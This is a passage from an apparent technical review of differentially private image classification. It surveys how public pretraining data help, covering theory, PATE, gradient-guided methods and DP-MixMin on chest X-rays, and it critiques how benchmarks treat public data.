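*On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compares linear probing with full fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network under continuous noisy training. In the long run, its upper bound on the loss of a linear probe is e + kσ², where k is the number of features, σ is the noise scale, and e is the error of the best possible linear layer on the frozen features. The upper bound for full fine-tuning doesn't contain e, since training can correct the features, but its noise term grows with the input dimension, which is much larger than k. These bounds suggest, but don't prove, that a linear probe should do better when the features are good or the noise is large.

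The experimental results mostly followed the predicted order. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet without labels. In the middle column, half of the passes over the data trained only the last layer and the other half trained the whole network.

| Noise σ | Linear probe | Probe, then full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
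| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

Ke and colleagues used batches of only 64 images, which makes the noise in each averaged gradient large. The smallest values of σ here also give almost no formal protection. De and colleagues used far larger batches, which probably explains why full fine-tuning did so well. How much the number of trainable weights matters therefore depends on the batch size and the privacy budget.

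The benefit of public pretraining also depends on how well the features separate the classes. Late in ordinary training, the last-layer features of all images in a class shrink toward one point, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible, a pattern called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern to study private training of a last layer with p features. It defines β as the largest gap, in any coordinate, between an image's features and the ideal point for its class. If β is at most 1/√p, the number of private images needed for a given error rate doesn't depend on p. Above that threshold, the number grows with pβ², and stricter privacy multiplies part of it by a larger factor.

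Wang and colleagues measured β on CIFAR-10 for two networks pretrained on ImageNet. The median was about 0.10 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for ResNet-50, and the transformer was more accurate. Both values look too large for the guarantee. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its threshold is about 0.022 and its pβ² is about 82. In practice, increasing the number of features did not hurt private training on the transformer's features, but it did after the researchers slightly perturbed them. Reducing the perturbed features to their main directions of variation removed the problem. So good features can make their number nearly irrelevant, but private training loses this advantage more easily than ordinary training does.

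### Finding a good region first

Ganesh and colleagues offer a different explanation. A network's loss, as a function of its weights, has many valleys, or basins, some much deeper than others. They suggest that training first has to reach a good basin and then has an easier, nearly convex problem inside it. Near a random start, the gradient toward the right basin may be small, and the noise added for privacy can send the weights into a worse one. Public pretraining would bring the weights into a good basin without that noise, leaving private training the easier problem.

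Choosing among many options is known to require more data under DP. For example, finding the 100 coins in a large collection that land heads most often takes at least about ten times as many flips per coin with DP as without, ignoring constant factors.

To prove that a gap of this kind can exist, Ganesh and colleagues built a loss function with two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + p · q(θ₁) · ℓ₂(θ₂).

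Here p is any whole number, θ₁ has p⁴ weights and θ₂ has p. The factor q is 0 at the starting point and 1 once θ₁ is inside the basin, so training gives no information about θ₂ until θ₁ reaches the basin. Minimizing ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ amounts to estimating an average from examples. With n examples in D dimensions, the error of such an estimate is about 1/n without privacy and 1/n + D/(ε²n²) with it.

Suppose that p = 100, ε = 1, and there are 100 public and 10,000 private examples:

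- With private data alone, θ₁ has 100 million dimensions and the privacy term is 10⁸/10⁸ = 1, so training never reliably finds the basin.
- With public data alone, θ₁ has an error of only 1/100, but θ₂ also has an error of 1/100, which the factor p multiplies to 1.
- With both, public data find the basin, and private data then bring the multiplied error of θ₂ down to about 1/100.

The theorem holds for every p. Any method that uses only p public examples, or only p² private ones at ε = 1, leaves a loss that doesn't shrink as p grows, for at least one distribution of the data. Ordinary training on the public examples followed by DP-SGD on the private ones brings the excess loss down to about 1/p. A second theorem covers public data from a different distribution. Even when the public examples contain no information about θ₂, so that no number of them is enough to solve the task alone, pretraining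 on them still works because they identify the basin.

Ganesh and colleagues caution against concluding that public data are strictly necessary. In the first construction, either p² public examples or a large enough private set would suffice alone. They state that p⁵ private examples are enough, but the error formula implies that about p^2.5 would be, or 100,000 at p = 100. Having 100 public examples therefore reduces the number of private examples needed by roughly 90,000. They also proved a version of the first theorem for a convex loss whose weights must stay within a fixed region. A convex loss has a single valley, so the gap doesn't depend on basins. The gap requires one part of the problem to have very many dimensions and another to need many examples, which makes this explanation similar to the one about noise.

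Their experiments test the order of training more directly. They treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and 58,000 as private, and split 200 passes over the public images between pretraining before the private phase and further training after it. Accuracy was highest when all 200 passes came first, though it improved little beyond about 100 pretraining passes. Pretraining also did best with 30 passes over 20,000 public images from CINIC-10, a similar dataset of small images. Many passes over 2,000 images at the end may overfit them, so the CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of basin.

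Another experiment used no public data and used extra privacy budget to reduce the noise in either the first or the last pass over the training data. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% with less noise in the first pass and 52.0% with less noise in the last. At ε = 3 the figures were 49.6% and 48.0%, and at ε = 1 they were 46.7% and 46.3%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. Theory and experiments for convex problems favour less noise at the end, so the result fits the idea that early training is a different kind of problem. However, the effect is small, and the networks were far less accurate than De and colleagues' at the same privacy budget.

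The most direct evidence for basins comes from speech recognition. Ganesh and colleagues trained three versions of a network on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The first was trained without privacy on all the recordings, the second was trained privately from scratch on 90% of them, and the third was pretrained on the other 10% before 1,000 private steps. Both private versions had ε = 9.8. The pretrained network ended at a distance of 671 from the non-private one, in the same basin. The network trained from scratch ended 1,738 away from the non-private one, with a ridge of high loss between them. The public recordings came from the same collection as the private ones, which favours pretraining. Separate ordinary training runs also often end in separate basins, so the ridge doesn't show that noise put the network trained from scratch in a poor basin.

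### Fewer steps and fewer private images

Good features also shorten training. At the same privacy budget and sampling rate, cutting a run from 2,500 steps to 10 would allow about 16 times less noise in each step. Without privacy, extra steps only take more computing time, and De and colleagues note that they almost always improve training accuracy. Under DP, they found that training and validation accuracy for their 16-layer network both peaked at about 2,500 steps and fell in longer runs.

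Ten training steps can be enough for a layer on top of good features, but not for a network trained from scratch. Mehta and colleagues got each of their best results in at most ten steps, each using the whole private set. On ImageNet at ε = 0.1, a single step gave 84.3% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier found that handcrafted features also speed up training, even without privacy, when the learning rate is low. Private training often needs a low learning rate because the rate multiplies the noise as well as the gradient. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that deep networks trained from scratch would need about ten times as many private images to overtake the handcrafted features.

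Pretraining adds most at small ε, partly because a pretrained model can learn in fewer steps. De and colleagues found that the best number of steps was roughly proportional to ε, so a strict privacy budget favors a model that learns quickly. With a generous budget, though, many very noisy steps can work better than a few cleaner ones, even for a pretrained model. At ε = 8, De and colleagues trained the last layer of a pretrained 200-layer network on ImageNet for 4,000 steps, or about 800 passes over the data, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

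The same saving appears when the number of private images is the limit. Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, analysed linear regression in d dimensions where the solutions to the public and private tasks all lie in a shared subspace with only k dimensions. Public data locate the subspace, and private data then fit a solution inside it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, private regression on n examples has an error of

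- d/n + d²/(n²ε²) in the full space, and
- k/n + k²/(n²ε²) in the subspace, if public data have located it exactly.

The first term in each is the error from limited data, and the second is the error added by privacy. If the subspace has a tenth of the dimensions, the first term falls tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Public data therefore help most when privacy accounts for most of the error, as it does with a small private set or a strict privacy budget. This is a simpler explanation of why private training gains more than the theory of basins offers, but it applies only to a linear model.

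Thaker and colleagues assume only that the public tasks share the subspace with the private one, so public data alone may be useless for the private task and still make that task much easier to learn. They checked this assumption on features that CLIP computes for images of lymph node tissue, and found that most of the variation lay in relatively few directions. In a simulation with d = 25, k = 5 and ε = 1.1, increasing the public examples from 500 to 2,000 brought the error close to that of knowing the subspace exactly. Estimating the subspace more precisely helped little beyond that point because privacy noise dominated the error.

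### When the features don't match

Thaker and colleagues also showed how imperfect public features increase the error bound. If the subspace estimated from public data is off by an angle whose sine is s, the bound gains a term s². More private images can't remove this term as long as the solution has to stay in the estimated subspace. Thaker and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no private method of this type can avoid the term.

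Theoretical work on how features form during private training is recent. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies only two earlier theoretical works on features in private learning, both about final accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how a mismatch between public and private features affects a small image network with one layer of trainable filters. In its model, each image consists of one patch with the feature of its class and one patch of random noise. The filters learn these features in pretraining, and the private images contain the same features rotated by an angle θ.

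Their bound on the loss after private fine-tuning has three parts: the pretrained network's starting loss on the private task, an error from limited data, and an error from the privacy noise. The contribution of the starting loss shrinks with more training. Only the starting loss depends on θ, and it rises as θ grows. If it exceeds the starting loss of a random network, pretraining can be worse than no pretraining. Ordinary training could run until the bad start no longer mattered, but in private training more steps require more noise for the same ε.

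The formula gives a rough idea of how large the mismatch must be before pretraining might do harm. A random network that guesses between two classes has a loss of about ln 2, or 0.69. If the random patch is negligible, the pretrained network's starting loss passes that value at an angle between 45° and 63°, depending on how strongly it has learned the features. Because the result relies on an upper bound for the final loss, it shows only that pretraining may do harm.

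Xu and Chen also pretrained networks on ordinary images and fine-tuned them privately at ε = 3 on rotated images. The table gives accuracy in percent. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Private task and network | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70 | 59 | 51 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 66 | 43 | 37 |

The stronger network lost the most accuracy, falling from 91% to 37%, and did worse than the small one at rotations of 45° or more. It is less clear whether either did worse than a network with no pretraining. A small network of the same design, trained from scratch on upright CIFAR-10 images at ε = 3, reached 58%, compared with 51% and 49% for the pretrained one. But it had the full training set, while the pretrained networks were fine-tuned on only part of the 10,000 test images. Rotation is also an artificial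 mismatch, and Thaker and colleagues saw gains from public features on satellite and tissue images, which look little like web photographs.

### What public data can buy in convex problems

For convex problems, researchers have proved how much public data can help in the worst case. Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024), in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization*, considered n labelled examples in total, of which n_pub are public and come from the same distribution as the private ones. For a model with d weights, they proved that no private method can guarantee an error smaller than about

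min{ 1/√n_pub, 1/√n + √d/(nε) }.

The first expression is the error from ordinary training on the public examples alone. The second is the error from treating every example as private. A cleverer combination of the two kinds of data can therefore improve the worst case only by a constant factor. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023) independently reached the same limit, up to logarithmic factors, in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*. Public data lower the error substantially only if n_pub exceeds about n²ε²/d or is a large share of all the data.

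With n = 50,000 and ε = 1, the threshold for a model with 8.9 million weights is about 280 public examples. It is this low because private training in that many dimensions is so poor that training on a small public set alone does as well. For a linear layer with 6,410 weights, the threshold is about 390,000, more than the whole dataset, so only a large share of public data would help. These figures leave out constants, and a deep network isn't convex, so they show the scale of the effect but can't predict accuracy.

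The limit is compatible with the large gains from pretraining because it applies to the hardest problem of its kind, while Ganesh and colleagues constructed a particular problem where combining public and private data works better. The limit also takes the model's inputs as given. Pretraining on ImageNet changes the inputs to the last layer from pixels to features that already separate the classes, which makes the private problem easier. Constant factors can also matter in practice. Lowy and colleagues weighted public and private gradients differently and cut the test error on CIFAR-10 by 8–9% for logistic regression and by up to 18.9% for a Wide-ResNet, compared with the simple strategies.

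Unlabelled public data can help more than the limit for labelled data suggests. One example is learning a threshold, such as the brightness above which a picture counts as "day". Without privacy, a handful of examples is enough, but no DP method can learn a threshold in general when the possible values are unlimited. A small set of unlabelled public examples makes private learning possible by narrowing the candidate thresholds to a short list.

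Ullah and colleagues extended this idea to linear classifiers and related models. Their method uses unlabelled public examples to find a low-dimensional subspace, then projects the private data onto it before training. The error is about 1/√n + 1/√(nε), where n now counts only the private examples, and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. This requires about nε unlabelled public examples, up to logarithmic factors, so 50,000 private examples at ε = 1 would need about 50,000 public ones. Ullah and colleagues proved that a larger public set can't improve this rate and that a smaller one makes it worse.

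## In what other ways can public images help, and how should they be chosen?

Public data has uses beyond pretraining on labelled images. Models trained on private images can pass on what they learned by labelling public ones, and a network can learn useful features from unlabelled public images. Public images can also guide the noisy steps of private training. The gain depends heavily on how closely the public images resemble the private ones, and many experiments take their "public" images from the private dataset, which makes the resemblance nearly perfect.

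### Letting private models label public images

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, trains its final model on public images only. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced it in this form:

1. Divide the private images into shards that have no image in common.
2. Train an ordinary classifier, called a teacher, on each shard, without any noise.
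3. Give an unlabelled public image to every teacher and count the votes for each class.
4. Add random noise to each count, and release only the name of the class with the highest noisy count.
5. Repeat this for a limited number of public images, train a new classifier, the student, on them, and publish the student but not the teachers.

A private image can influence only the teacher that trained on it, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from one class to another, two counts change by one each, and the noise hides a change of that size. The teachers may memorize their images because nobody outside has access to the teachers. They can be any kind of classifier, since they need no clipping or special network design. The student's owner can publish its weights without increasing ε, since everything after the noisy votes is post-processing.

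Every released label adds to ε, so the student has to learn from few labels and many unlabelled images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, 250 teachers, each trained on 240 images, averaged 83.9% accuracy, and their noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. The student had 9,000 unlabelled images and got labels for 100 of them. It reached 98.0%, compared with 99.2% for a non-private network trained on the whole private set. The student was more accurate than the vote because it also learned from the unlabelled images.

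Under ordinary composition, releasing those 100 labels would give ε ≈ 5.8. Papernot and colleagues proved a bound of 2.04 by taking the votes into account. If 230 of 250 teachers vote for "7", changing one vote almost never changes the winner, so the answer reveals almost nothing about any single image. But this ε is calculated from private votes, so publishing its exact value leaks a little information. The 2016 results leave out the noise that would prevent this, which the researchers estimated at less than 0.5 for MNIST.

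When the teachers disagree, labeling an image uses more of the privacy budget, and the label is more likely to be wrong. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) therefore made the teachers answer only when they largely agree. Their method adds noise to the leading class's vote count and gives the student a label only if the result reaches a threshold, typically 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. They also replaced the original Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces large errors less often. When the leading class is ahead by four times the noise scale, they estimate the chance of a wrong answer at about 2% with Laplace noise and one in ten million with Gaussian noise.

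The table compares the two versions, with accuracies in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Glyph contains 150 kinds of printed symbol from computer fonts.

| Private data | Version | Labels released | ε | Student | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| MNIST | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7 | 92.8 |
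| SVHN | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| Glyph | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5 | 82.2 |

A further variant also skips images on which the student already agrees with the teachers. It reached 73.2% on Glyph at ε = 0.84.

PATE needs many private images because each teacher trains only on its own shard. Glyph had 65 million images, so each of 5,000 teachers got about 13,000. If CIFAR-10 were split among 250 teachers, each would get 200 images, probably too few to train an accurate network from scratch.

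The student's public images also have to resemble the private ones. The 2016 paper argues that this is not a severe restriction, since unlabelled and non-sensitive images often exist even for medical tasks. The image experiments don't test that argument, because the student's "public" images were always of the same kind as the private ones. They came from the test set of the same collection for MNIST and SVHN, and from held-out images for Glyph.

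### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised methods such as contrastive learning can also pretrain a model on unlabelled public images. Tramèr and Boneh pretrained this way on ImageNet without its labels, then privately trained a linear layer on the features. They reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, compared with 67.2% for their ScatterNet features. De and colleagues later reached 95.4% at the same ε after pretraining with labels, but they used a different network and fine-tuned all of it, so the labels may account for little of the difference.

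In 2022, Asadian, Weidner and Jiang pretrained a network on many altered crops of a single engineered image. A private classifier trained on the resulting features was more accurate than one trained on handcrafted features at the same privacy budget. Much of what a network learns early, such as how to detect edges and textures, evidently doesn't require a large collection of images. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' results on random patterns. A person can also check one image for privacy problems by hand, which is impractical with a million.

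### Guiding the noisy steps

Pretraining ends before private training begins, but some methods use public images at every step of private training. Gradients computed on these images can reveal the few directions that contain most of the private gradients' energy, without using any of the privacy budget.

Gradient embedding perturbation (Yu et al., 2021) uses the gradients of 2,000 ImageNet images to define a low-dimensional subspace for training on CIFAR-10. It splits each private gradient into its projection onto this subspace and a remainder, then clips and adds noise to each part separately. The projection receives little total noise because it has few coordinates. The remainder has as many coordinates as the full gradient, but if the subspace captures most of the gradient, the remainder is short and can be clipped to a small length, which reduces the noise it needs.

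In 2022, Amid and colleagues used public images to set the size of the training steps. Their method is a form of mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by using a chosen function to measure how far apart two settings of the weights are. They chose the loss on the public images as that function. The weights move less in directions where that loss curves steeply, and the noise does less damage there. For large networks, they approximated this by averaging the noisy private gradient with a public one.

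DOPE-SGD, which Nasr and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates synthetic images from the public ones and trains on both. It also clips the difference between each private gradient and a public one, rather than the private gradient itself as in DP-SGD, then adds the public gradient back. If the two gradients are similar, their difference is short, so a small clipping length discards little of it.

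Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, avoid private gradients altogether. Zeroth-order optimization estimates the slope of the loss f by evaluating it at two nearby settings of the weights. For weights x, a random direction u and a small distance λ, the estimate for one image is

[f(x + λu) − f(x − λu)] / 2λ.

This is a single number, so clipping it is trivial and only one number per step needs noise. The drawback is that a random direction in a space of millions of dimensions is nearly useless. Gong and Li's method, PAZO, uses public gradients to find better directions, and it comes in three versions:

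- PAZO-M averages the zeroth-order estimate with a public gradient.
- PAZO-P draws its random directions only from combinations of a few public gradients.
- PAZO-S computes several public gradients and takes the step that most reduces a noisy measurement of the private loss.

Gong and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network trained from a random start. The table gives accuracy in percent.

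| Method | Public images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | No | 46.7 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| Gradient embedding perturbation | Yes | Failed | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Mirror descent | Yes | 64.3 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
| DOPE-SGD | Yes | 64.8 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Zeroth-order | No | 47.0 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| PAZO-M | Yes | 70.9 | 71.3 | 70.5 |

PAZO-M is the most accurate method at ε = 0.1, and its accuracy hardly changes with the privacy budget, which Gong and Li present as robustness. This also suggests that most of its accuracy comes from the public images. Ordinary training on them alone reached 66.1%, so the private images added only four to five points to PAZO-M's accuracy at any budget. Mirror descent and DOPE-SGD did worse at ε = 0.1 than training on the public images alone, because their private gradients were mostly noise.

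The baselines in this comparison are also weak. Every private method used batches of 64 images, far smaller than those in De and colleagues' recipe. At ε = 1, PAZO-M did no better than Tang and colleagues' pretraining on random patterns, which uses no photographs.

PAZO's clearer advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, a step of PAZO-M took 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.42 for DP-SGD and 0.83 for gradient embedding perturbation. The 16-fold speedup highlighted in the paper is relative to gradient embedding perturbation, the slowest of the three.

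Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, propose a method that adds noise only once. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, on many public datasets. To use it on private data, they convert each private image into a short list of numbers, clip the lists, average them and add noise to the average. The hypernetwork then turns this noisy average into weights. The method doesn't train on the private images, so noise doesn't accumulate over thousands of steps. They used it to adapt an image generator to as few as 128 private images, and it produced more realistic images than DP-SGD. They did not test it on classification.

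### What "4% public" assumes

Following Nasr and colleagues, Gong and Li set aside 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 2,000 images, as public data. They made the classes slightly unbalanced to imitate a mild mismatch between public and private data. For Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they set aside a random 4%. Ganesh and colleagues also used 2,000 training images as the public set in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

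This convention assumes that an organization has a small set of images that need no protection, look like the private ones and carry the same labels. A hospital might have such a set if some patients agreed to publish their scans, but those patients may differ from the rest in age, illness or the scanner used. The privacy guarantee covers only the other 96% of the images. Using 2,000 ImageNet images, as Yu and colleagues do, requires a weaker assumption because nobody in the private dataset has to give up protection.

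A small matched set is also very useful by itself. Training on only the 2,000 public CIFAR-10 images gave 66.1% accuracy, while De and colleagues' best network trained from scratch on all 50,000 images reached 56.8% at ε = 1. A method that uses such a set should therefore be compared with ordinary training on the public images alone, as well as with DP-SGD.

Gong and Li measured how a worse match affects accuracy. At ε = 1, the accuracy of PAZO-M fell from 71.3% with slightly unbalanced public classes to 66.7% with strongly unbalanced ones. Their error bounds for all three versions of PAZO contain a term that grows with γ, the largest distance between the public and private gradients during training, and collecting more private images doesn't remove it. Thaker and colleagues' bound for a misaligned public subspace has the same property.

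### Choosing by gradient similarity

An organization without public images that closely match its private ones has to choose among imperfect sets, and a poor choice can make pretraining useless. The 2025 benchmark DPImageBench found that public pretraining does not always improve private image synthesis, in which a generator learns to produce artificial images that resemble the private ones.

Pretraining on each candidate, fine-tuning privately and keeping the best takes computing time, and every trial uses the private images and adds to ε. Gu, Kamath and Wu proposed a faster test in 2023, called gradient subspace distance. It gives random labels to some private images and to some images from each candidate, and computes the gradients of a single model on all of them. For each set, it finds the few directions that contain most of the gradients' energy, and measures how far apart the private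 and public directions are. The candidate with the smallest distance becomes the public dataset. The reasoning resembles that behind gradient projection: pretraining on public images whose gradients point the same way as the private ones should help the network learn something relevant.

Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, identify several limits of this test. Because the labels are random, the distance depends only on the images, so two candidates with the same images get the same score even if one has far more useful labels. The test also selects a single source when a combination might be better. Gu, Kamath and Wu described a private version of the selection step but did not run it as part of a complete private training pipeline.

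### Choosing a mixture privately: DP-MixMin

Chen and colleagues' own method, DP-MixMin, learns how much weight to give each of k public datasets. The weights λ₁, …, λₖ are positive and add up to one, and each is the fraction of pretraining examples that come from its dataset. The number of mixtures worth trying grows exponentially with k, so trying them all is impractical when k is large.

The method avoids these trials with a result that Thudi and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose that the public datasets contain the same kind of image and differ only in their labels. A perfect classifier trained on a mixture would then give each image the weighted average of the probabilities that perfect classifiers for the separate datasets would give. It is therefore enough to train one model fᵢ per dataset and average their outputs, which turns the search into

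minimize the average of L(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₖfₖ(x), y) over private examples (x, y),

where L is the cross-entropy or squared error. The prediction is linear in the weights λ, so the problem is convex, with no poor valleys for noise to push the weights into. It is also tiny. With 14 datasets there are 14 numbers to learn, and at the same σ and clipping length, the noise vector for a network of 11 million weights would be nearly 900 times as long.

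Chen and colleagues tested the method on ChestX-ray14, a set of about 112,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) labeled for 14 findings. They treated detecting each finding as a separate private task. The public data came from either CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, two other chest X-ray collections with 14 labels each. Chen and colleagues treated each public label as a separate dataset, so the mixture determines how much each public finding matters for a given private one.

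For each task, the procedure has four stages:

1. Train a public model that predicts all 14 public labels, without using any private images.
2. Set aside 10% of the private training images, about 9,000, and learn the 14 weights from them with a variant of DP-SGD.
3. Pretrain a new 18-layer network on the public X-rays, with the weighted sum of each X-ray's 14 labels as the target.
4. Fine-tune that network with DP-SGD on the other 90% of the private training images.

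The second and fourth stages each satisfy ε = 1, and so does the whole procedure. The two stages use separate parts of the private data, so each image affects only one of them and the total ε is the larger of the two values, not their sum. This rule is called parallel composition. Splitting the data leaves fewer images for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also tried using every image in both stages and dividing the privacy budget, with ε = 0.1 for the weights and 0.9 for fine-tuning, and got similar results. This is expected because the effect of the noise depends roughly on ε multiplied by the number of images, and a tenth of the images at full budget gives the same product as all the images at a tenth of the budget.

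Chen and colleagues measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. An AUC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The table gives the macro AUC, the unweighted average over the 14 findings, in percent for pretraining on CheXpert.

| Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
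|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Equal weights | 67.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| Random search over mixtures | 66.7 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| DP-MixMin | 70.7 | 71.9 | 72.9 |

DP-MixMin beats equal weights by 3.7 percentage points at ε = 1, 3.2 at ε = 2 and 2.9 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, it more than doubles the benefit of pretraining, from 3.4 points to 7.1. With MIMIC-CXR as the public data, the gains over equal weights are 3.3, 2.8 and 2.4 points. Random search does no better than equal weights, even though it selects its mixture without any privacy protection.

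The gain varied widely between findings. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, AUC rose from 71.0% to 87.2% at ε = 1 with CheXpert, which accounts for nearly a third of the total gain. The other 13 findings gained about 2.7 points on average. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) gained 8.3 points, edema and consolidation hardly changed, and pneumonia lost 2.3, a difference within the variation between runs. CheXpert has its own cardiomegaly label, so a mixture that favours it can pretrain the network on nearly the same task. Matching labels don't fully explain the gains, though, because the seven findings that are rare or lack a direct CheXpert counterpart still gained 3.4 points on average.

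Choosing the weights privately reduced performance only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared DP-MixMin at ε = 1 with a version that learned the weights without noise from all the private training images, then fine-tuned privately on all of them. The version with noise-free weights had a macro AUC only 0.1 points higher with CheXpert and 0.6 points higher with MIMIC-CXR. They also attacked the released weights. The strongest attack demonstrated a leak equivalent to ε = 0.13, well below the stated limit of 1. The same attack demonstrated leaks of up to ε = 5.6 from weights learned without noise, so releasing as few as 14 numbers can expose a patient.

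The theory behind the method assumes a perfect model for each public dataset. Real models are imperfect, but their quality mattered little in practice. For one medical finding, AUC stayed between 74.2% and 74.9% whether the CheXpert model trained for one pass over the data or six. Chen and colleagues also proved that, with k public datasets and a fixed error, the ε needed grows at most with √k for the convex method but can grow in proportion to k for private random search. They tested the √k rate by treating up to 1,000 ImageNet classes as separate sources for CIFAR-100 tasks, and the error of the learned weights grew with roughly the square root of the number of classes.

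The stated ε does not account for some uses of the NIH images. Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on one of the 14 tasks and chose how long to pretrain by checking performance on held-out NIH X-rays. The absolute results are also modest, since they trained a small network from random initialization to save computing time. They did not compare their X-ray mixtures with pretraining on everyday photographs.

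More importantly, the experiments tested only part of the general problem. All 14 sources in each mixture shared the same X-rays, as the theory requires. A hospital choosing between chest X-rays from another country, CT scans and ImageNet would be comparing different images as well as different labels. Thudi and colleagues describe a more general objective for such cases, but Chen and colleagues did not use it. Gradient subspace distance is designed for choosing between different kinds of image but can't weigh labels, so it and the method Chen and colleagues tested cover different parts of the choice.

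## How do benchmarks separate results with and without public data?

For years, benchmarks did not separate results by the public data used. Researchers pretrained classifiers on whatever public images they liked, trained them privately on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and compared their accuracy with everyone else's. Higher accuracy could come from a better private algorithm or just from better public images. Mokhtari and colleagues have proposed a benchmark that sorts results by public data, and they keep the results on a public leaderboard. This helps, but the leaderboard is out of date in ways that exaggerate the benefit of public data. Some of the smaller reported improvements also disappear on a different dataset.

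### Why the old comparisons misled

Tramèr and colleagues list six public sources that papers had used for the same private task, CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 with and without labels, ImageNet with and without labels, 2,000 random ImageNet images, and a single engineered picture of 600 × 225 pixels. It is hard to judge which private algorithm is better by comparing the accuracy of a method that starts from 1.3 million labelled photographs with that of one that starts from a single picture.

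They also object that the public and private images are often the same kind of picture. They say every CIFAR-10 class has an identical label in ImageNet, which is slightly overstated, because the 1,000-class ImageNet has antelopes but no deer, and its only horse class is the sorrel. Still, a network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognize nearly everything in CIFAR-10, so private training mostly adapts it to smaller pictures. Removing duplicate images doesn't help, because the two datasets overlap in subject matter even when they share no images. Abadi and colleagues, who pretrained on CIFAR-100, argued that its classes differ from CIFAR-10's. Later papers pretrained on ImageNet and didn't discuss whether the classes differ.

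The labels "public" and "private" look even stranger with JFT, because any researcher can download ImageNet, the private dataset in these experiments, while JFT, the public one, belongs to Google. Wortsman (2023) reports in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* that 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a counterpart in JFT.

A model pretrained on enough web images may gain almost nothing from private training. OpenAI's CLIP reaches 96.2% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0. With ImageNet pretraining, De and colleagues needed ε = 8 to beat that, and did so by only about half a point. On ImageNet, a similar model called BASIC-L reaches 85.7% zero-shot, compared with 84.4% for De and colleagues at ε = 1 and 86.8% for Berrada and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues compare pretrained results on CIFAR-10 to MNIST in ordinary computer vision, because only about two points of accuracy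 remain to be gained and the techniques that gain them may not work elsewhere.

The defence of these experiments is that their datasets stand in for sensitive ones and are used to demonstrate a method. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* openly describes a simulated split, with ImageNet as the private data and Places365 as the public data, and notes that Places365 contains only landscapes and buildings. Using Places365 reduces the overlap between the public and private data. Accuracy was much lower than with JFT, but the reduced overlap may not be the main reason, because JFT is also far larger.

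Tramèr and colleagues accept that the tasks were illustrations. They object to using them as the standard measure of progress, because a better score may come entirely from better non-private pretraining. In ordinary computer vision this matters less, since people may simply want the best classifier of everyday objects, however it was trained. Private classification of everyday objects is useful only as a guide to other tasks, and the guide works only if public data cover those tasks equally well. The position paper calls the world where they do "Transfermania" and the world where they don't "Privacyland". Finding out which one we live in requires testing on data that resemble the sensitive kind. (The paper's main objection, that scraped images may themselves be sensitive, is a separate matter and would remain even with perfect benchmarks.)

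### The benchmark of Mokhtari and colleagues

An earlier benchmark, *DPMLBench* (2023), compared the accuracy of private training algorithms and their resistance to membership inference on standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Algorithms that protect only the labels lost less accuracy but were easy to attack. *DPMLBench* came with reusable software, but it didn't address whether standard datasets are the right ones. Mokhtari (2024) took up that question in a master's thesis, *Revisiting Benchmarks for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification*. The later paper, whose authors include Tramèr and Kamath, turns the position paper's criticisms into rules.

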